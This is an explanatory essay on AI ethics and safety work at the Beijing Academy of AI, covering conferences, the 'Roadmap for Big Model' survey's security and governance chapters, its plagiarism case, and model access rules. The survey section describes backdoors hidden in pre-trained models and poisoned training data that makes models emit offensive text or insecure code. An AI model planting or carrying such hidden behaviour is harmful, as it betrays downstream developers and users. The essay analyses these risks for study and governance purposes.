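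Zeng also gave the example of schools in China, America and Europe that had tried cameras that recognise pupils' faces and emotions. Zeng thought the cameras damaged the relationship between teachers and pupils, and that a child observed by AI for 18 years might come to hate the technology. Zeng also noted that similar systems might detect bullying. The children's principles, published two months before the talk, protect privacy and dignity but do not mention emotion recognition. Zeng's slides did not deal with the state surveillance of ethnic minorities that TechNode had raised, but they did include a survey of 1,137 people during the pandemic, who, Zeng reported, never felt that they could forget about privacy.

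The other half of Zeng's work aimed to build machines that understand people. Peking University reported that at a Beijing forum in 2019, Zeng described a robot "self-model" meant to instil human values in AI. To reduce safety risks to other agents, a 2022 paper from the group applied a brain-inspired network to theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want. The weakness of this approach is that a machine could understand what people value without caring about it, and could use that understanding to manipulate them. Zeng's idea of harmony requires machines that share human concerns, which is much harder to test for than understanding.

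### The conferences, 2020 to 2022

BAAI's annual conference began in October 2019 and soon became one of the main events in Chinese AI. The second took place online from 21 to 24 June 2020, with five winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2020 BAAI Conference opens online* (2020) reports an audience of about 150,000. One of the conference's 19 forums was on AI ethics and governance, and a closing session covered safety, privacy and interpretability (research into why a model produces a given output). Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference* lists these topics but does not report what the speakers argued.

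Even less is known about ethics at the 2021 conference, which ran for three days from 1 June. Press coverage, including in the Global Times, centred on the launch of Wudao 2.0.

The 2022 conference is much better documented. It ran online from 31 May to 2 June as part of the Zhongguancun Forum, a larger technology event. The Beijing Municipal Government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022) announced 26 forums, and Synced reported more than 200 experts, 30,000 registrations and 100,000 online attendees. Huang opened the conference by presenting a new computing platform, the latest uses of Wudao and a simulated roundworm with all 302 of the real animal's neurons.

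BAAI organised the 1 June forum on ethics and governance with the Center for AI Governance and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), whose vice-dean, Liang Zheng, chaired it. I-AIIG's *Advancing AI trustworthiness* (2022) does not name Zeng among the speakers. The subtitle, "From Principles to Practices", addressed the complaint critics had made three years earlier. Zhao Zhiyun, who headed an AI research centre at the science ministry, said that organisations around the world had issued more than 100 documents on AI ethics and governance, and that a common understanding now existed.

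The speakers differed on what should come next. Wendell Wallach, an American ethicist, compared the rules in China, the United States and the European Union. He thought that China was moving fast and running large experiments that other countries could learn from, but that no single approach would be enough. Chen Xiaoping, a computer scientist, distinguished problems of rationality, controllability and social impact, and argued that each needed its own mix of law, ethics and technology. Osamu Sakura of the University of Tokyo presented a survey of how Japanese people feel about algorithmic bias and proposed training for users, designers and programmers.

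Li Renhan of Shanghai Jiao Tong University made the most practical proposal, a system for evaluating AI during its development, which Li called important infrastructure for future governance. Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, also asked for a system of evaluation, early warning and control. A body that could test models and act on the results would have been a real advance on the ethics centre's declarations, but I-AIIG's account does not specify who would run such a body or whether it could stop a release.

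Cynthia Dwork, an American computer scientist known for work on privacy, discussed a related problem in a keynote. An algorithm may give a patient a 70% chance of surviving cancer for five years, but the patient will live through those years only once, so it is unclear what the 70% means or how anyone could check it. Dwork and colleagues had studied when an algorithm's predictions are indistinguishable from real outcomes. Their results supported giving auditors "oracle access", which lets them test the algorithm on any case they choose, instead of only a record of its past predictions. Luke Zettlemoyer of Meta similarly said that having access to large language models only through an API was "deeply problematic for doing good science". BAAI's own researchers had run into this problem with GPT-3.

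General intelligence came up at the 2022 conference mainly as a goal. Jeff Clune, then at OpenAI, said that algorithms which design other AI systems were probably the fastest route to it and could create a kind of intelligence nobody had imagined. Synced's long account of the keynotes does not discuss what might go wrong, and the ethics forum, as I-AIIG reported it, dealt with regulation, bias and evaluation. The research called for in the fifteenth Beijing principle had little visible place at BAAI's main public event. Zeng's group had, however, published a paper in 2020 on catastrophic risks, from COVID-19 to the long-term safety of general intelligence. By June 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, AI risks and ethics were a particular focus of the conference, according to China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference*.

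Zeng later founded the Center for Long-term AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*. Singapore Conference on AI's *Yi ZENG* (2025) also lists the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment. "Superalignment" refers to keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with human values.

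## What BAAI's researchers wrote about the risks of large models

The people who built BAAI's models wrote more about the dangers of such models than BAAI's ethics centre did. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (Yuan and colleagues, 2022), a survey of about 200 pages by roughly 100 authors, went online on 26 March 2022. It covers 16 topics, from training data to protein research, including one chapter on reliability and security and another on governance. Sha Yuan, who had submitted the survey, withdrew it on 20 April, twelve days after a researcher at Google showed that parts of it came from other people's papers.

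In *Import AI 290*, Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI, called the survey a "statement of intent". He thought its content was similar to that of an August 2021 Stanford report on "foundation models", Stanford's name for large models. Ding and Xiao presume that BAAI meant the survey as a response to that report. Clark found it more interesting that well-funded researchers with ties to the Chinese government wanted to build very big models. In the West, private companies did most of this work and academics mostly criticised it.

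### One model under everything

Yuan and colleagues expected large models to take "the position of operating systems or basic development platforms" in AI. According to the governance chapter, this makes a pre-trained model "a single point of failure for all downstream applications." Few developers can afford to train a large model, so most fine-tune an existing one on a small number of examples. Fine-tuning corrects what those examples cover and may leave everything else unchanged, including faults the developer doesn't know about.

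As evidence, the survey cites several security experiments in which researchers hid unwanted behaviour in a pre-trained model and then found it in systems built on that model. One of the models was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Such behaviour can also stay hidden until someone adapts the model to a particular task, so a company could test the original model and find nothing wrong.

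By the same argument, a single repair to a shared model could in principle benefit everyone who uses it. This works best when the developer runs the model centrally. BAAI's partner companies held their own copies of its largest models, so each would have kept a faulty copy until it got a new one.

Yuan and colleagues describe three main security problems. The first is that models memorise private data. Researchers had recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, and had found that larger models leaked more than smaller ones. The second is poisoned training data. Developers collect more text from the web than anyone can read, so an outsider can plant material that makes the model produce offensive text, wrong translations or insecure code. The third is manipulated inputs, in which changes too small for a person to notice cause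 a model to give a wrong answer.

Defences against manipulated inputs were weak even for small models. On a standard test with tiny photographs, the best-defended models got less than 67% right when an attacker could alter each pixel slightly. Many defences also required too much computation for very large models. The survey recommends more testing in simulation, because testing some systems in the real world could be dangerous. It also recommends adding explicit knowledge and logical reasoning to the models, as Tang Jie wanted to do for other reasons.

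The security chapter says that developers judged most large models by their test scores and seldom examined their security thoroughly. The survey's evaluation chapter does little to address this, since it is about performance and efficiency. It rightly criticises tests that models can pass by picking up irrelevant clues, such as the presence of the word "no". Its nine guidelines for better tests concern matters like accurate labelling, balance and difficulty. Following them would improve tests of language ability, but would not show whether a model leaks private data or can be turned to harmful uses.

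### Six aims for governance

Peng Cui, Lingxiao Huang and four others wrote the governance chapter. One of the four, Zheng Liang, is probably the Liang Zheng of Tsinghua who chaired BAAI's ethics forum that June. Neither Zeng Yi nor any of Zeng's regular co-authors at the ethics centre is listed as an author.

Cui and colleagues define governance as evaluating, guiding and supervising a model throughout its life, from data collection to use. They wanted to balance development and security, and thought each depended on the other. Much of their case for governance is a case for building large models, which they expected to encourage better Chinese datasets, new chips and new industries. They set out six aims.

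The "AI for good" principle is the vaguest. Under it, models should be human-centred and trustworthy, contribute to sustainable development, and not cause a "loss of human value". The chapter cites Plato's classification of goods here but derives no test from it.

The chapter defines security mostly in terms of data. It says developers should keep data confidential, intact and available, and the state should have "dominant power" over data that matters to national security, the economy or the public interest. That means cataloguing the data, keeping it in the country and controlling its transfer abroad. This follows China's Data Security Law of 2021. The definition focuses more on protecting the state and data owners from thieves and foreign powers than on protecting people from the model.

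One of the two technical ways the chapter discusses to protect people whose data is in the training set is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen examples from a trained model. It could satisfy a person's legal right to have data deleted, and could also undo the effects of poisoned training data. But there was little research on how to do it efficiently in a very large model, and the process can reveal private information.

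Differential privacy instead limits in advance how much the model can depend on any one example. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single example, and that M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness. For every set S of possible results, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for exceptions. A small ε gives strong protection. If ε is 0.1, including one person's data can raise the probability of any result by only about 10%, apart from the allowance. If ε is 8, the probability can rise almost 3,000-fold, which guarantees very little. Cui and colleagues note that developers usually choose large values because small ones make the model perform much worse.

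The researchers consider interpretability most important where decisions carry high stakes, as in medicine, finance and the courts. They write that people should be able to understand and challenge automated decisions. The chapter also mentions a worry in the financial sector that widespread use of opaque models could create risks for the whole economy.

The chapter covers fairness in the most detail. Training data can misrepresent some groups or leave them out, labels can reflect old stereotypes, a model can amplify the bias in its data, and developers can introduce their own prejudices. As evidence, the chapter reports that GPT-3 linked 83% of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women, and that some systems did worse at detecting darker-skinned faces. Attempts to make a model perfectly fair with respect to one characteristic may reduce its accuracy or harm people with respect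 to another, and methods for removing toxic language may disadvantage minorities.

Nearly all of this evidence is about American models and society. The chapter reports that GPT-3 associated Islam with violence, but it does not show what a Chinese model would write about ethnic minorities, migrant workers or women in China. It reports no test of Wudao for bias, although BAAI had been releasing Wudao models for a year.

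In this chapter, robustness means that a model keeps working on data unlike its training data. This is hard to test because nobody knows in advance how real-world data will differ from the training set.

The last aim is accountability, which includes responsible innovation and preventing abuse. Cui and colleagues draw on definitions from IBM and the OECD and on a framework from the US Government Accountability Office, which covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. They write that there is "still a long way to go" in putting these ideas into practice. One reason is that developers cannot properly account for a decision they cannot explain, so accountability depends on progress in interpretability.

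The chapter proposes that government, developers, users and outside organisations cooperate to pursue all six. It would allow trial uses of large models if they met a basic safety standard, and would revise the rules as the technology changed. But it doesn't define that standard or name a body that could stop a release. It takes its basic principles from the eight national Governance Principles of June 2019, not from BAAI's own Beijing AI Principles, which had called for research on the risks of general intelligence and superintelligence.

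### Control in the risk chapters

The failures described in the security and governance chapters begin with an attacker, bad data, an unfamiliar situation, or a developer's mistake or prejudice. Neither chapter discusses people losing control of an AI system, or a model pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

The closest Cui and colleagues come to discussing AI that acts on its own is the word "controllability", which appears in the list of national principles and again under accountability, where they hope for "autonomy, controllability, and accountability of big models". The word probably echoes 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable"), a common phrase in Chinese technology policy for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. They also write that more transparent algorithms would help people control and modify large models. That would be useful with a system that resisted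 correction, but nothing in the text suggests that they had such a system in mind.

The omission is noticeable because BAAI's leaders said openly that they were working towards general intelligence, and the Stanford report had a section on AI safety and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. A fairly innocent explanation is that the survey summarised existing technical work, and most engineers in 2022, in China and elsewhere, thought of loss of control as a problem for much later systems, if they thought of it at all. A hundred people set out to map the field and did not treat loss of control as one of the main risks, but that does not mean they had considered the danger and dismissed it.

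### The plagiarism case

On 8 April 2022, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Google Brain, showed in *A Case of Plagarism in Machine Learning Research* that the survey contained text from at least a dozen other papers (Carlini, 2022). Carlini had co-written a paper on finding and removing duplicate text in training data. One of his co-authors was reading the survey and thought some of it sounded familiar, and several paragraphs turned out to come from their paper.

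Carlini then used the tools from that paper to look for more copying, searching a collection of almost every paper accepted at the leading machine-learning conferences for runs of at least ten words that appeared in the survey and in exactly one earlier paper. Requiring exactly one earlier paper excluded stock phrases such as copyright notices. Carlini checked the worst matches by hand and left out those where the survey's authors had reused their own work. The collection did not include papers that no conference had accepted, so the search may have missed some copying.

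Carlini also noted that about 1% of accepted papers contained a larger share of copied text than the survey did, and asked readers not to start a witch hunt. Perhaps some junior authors thought that a citation allowed them to copy the words. Journalists cited by Ding and Xiao suspected that senior researchers had handed the writing to graduate students, some of whom had as little as a week for a whole section.

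BAAI responded quickly, issuing a statement on 13 April and apologising on Twitter the next day, according to CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022). It said it had asked the authors to review the text rigorously, and promised that a panel of outside experts would investigate and that those responsible would be held to account. No result seems to have become public.

The governance chapter also contains copied text. Its discussion of fairness includes two passages copied almost word for word. One, which is among Carlini's examples, explains that a model can still be biased at the sentence level after developers have removed bias from individual words. The other describes how to swap sensitive words for others. None of Carlini's examples comes from the security chapter's discussions of manipulated inputs and poisoned data, but his list was incomplete.

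The plagiarism makes the survey much weaker evidence of what its authors believed. A student with a week to fill a section may copy a sentence about bias without having any view on bias. The technical summaries are the most doubtful evidence, though the experiments they describe were real and the argument about shared flaws does not depend on who phrased it. The policy passages are more likely to be the authors' own, because they refer to Chinese law and national principles and their English is rougher. But Carlini's search did not cover policy papers, so it could not rule out copying in those passages. The plagiarism matters less for what the survey leaves out, since it doesn't explain why nobody added a passage on loss of control.

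### What other model papers discussed

A year before the survey, Clark (2021) wrote in *Import AI 239* that a paper on M6, the Alibaba and Tsinghua model that later became part of Wudao 2.0, did not discuss bias or ethics. Clark thought this was unusual for papers about such models but typical of those from Chinese research organisations, and asked readers to send counterexamples.

Ding and Xiao quote this remark as an example of the conventional view they set out to correct. For 12 of the 26 Chinese projects they studied, a paper or official announcement discussed ethics or governance, mainly bias, misuse and environmental harm. They caution against taking this rhetoric "at face value" but see it as a sign of growing awareness.

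The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Clark wrote in March 2021, before 24 of the 26 models came out, and the four papers whose discussions Ding and Xiao describe all date from October to December 2021. Clark's description was probably fair at the time, and by the end of 2022 it still fitted 14 of the 26 projects, which had nothing on the subject.

In October 2021 Alibaba's researchers published a paper on M6-10T, a successor to M6 with ten trillion parameters. They warned that people could use such models to generate fake news, and said they had tried to remove hate speech, terrorism and pornography from the training data but could not catch all of it. They recommended limiting access to models not trained on widely used public datasets.

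The clearest example from the Wudao family is WenLan 2.0, a model for images and text from the same month. Its developers, led by a group at Renmin University, described it in *Towards artificial general intelligence via a multimodal foundation model*. According to Ding and Xiao, the paper says that AI models are likely to learn human prejudices from their data and warns that they may become steadily better at producing fake news and other manipulative content. This admission is more direct than anything in the survey's governance chapter because the developers were writing about the type of model they had just built.

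The most concrete example came from outside BAAI. The server maker Inspur published samples of biased text from its model, Yuan 1.0. When a tester entered opinions about the persistence of patriarchy, the model generated text claiming that fertility was the basis of women's social status. Inspur's researchers explained that the model imitates the style and content of a user's input, so people could steer even an unbiased model towards such statements. That is true, but the explanation shifts some of the responsibility from the developer to the user.

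Environmental harm is the easiest of the three subjects for a developer to raise. Inspur changed the design and training of Yuan 1.0 to cut emissions, and Baidu and Alibaba described methods that reduced the computation their models needed. These changes also saved money or time, so they are weak evidence of ethical concern. Publishing a model's offensive output or recommending limits on who may use it is better evidence, because it disadvantages the developer.

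### Who could use the models

Access rules also help show whether developers acted on the concerns they expressed. In January 2023 Ding and Xiao applied to use the four Chinese models or platforms that were then open to the public: Inspur's Yuan 1.0, Baidu's Wenxin, BAAI's Wudao platform and GLM-130B, the bilingual model from Tang's group. All four had user agreements that prohibited harmful content and disclaimed responsibility for what the models produced.

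Applicants for Yuan 1.0 and GLM-130B had to describe their background and what they intended to do with the model, but the Wudao platform and Wenxin had no similar screening. BAAI therefore had no single policy on access, and whether a model had a form seems to have depended on which team released it. The file name of the Wudao agreement suggests that BAAI wrote it in late May 2021, a few days before launching Wudao 2.0 and well before most of the papers that discuss misuse.

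Clark had expected any large models from BAAI to spread more evenly through Chinese AI than a private company's would, and thought this had "vast" implications for safety. Screening applicants matters more for a model that people can download, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut off those who break the rules. Once an approved applicant had downloaded GLM-130B, its developers had no practical way to check that the applicant was using it for the stated purpose.
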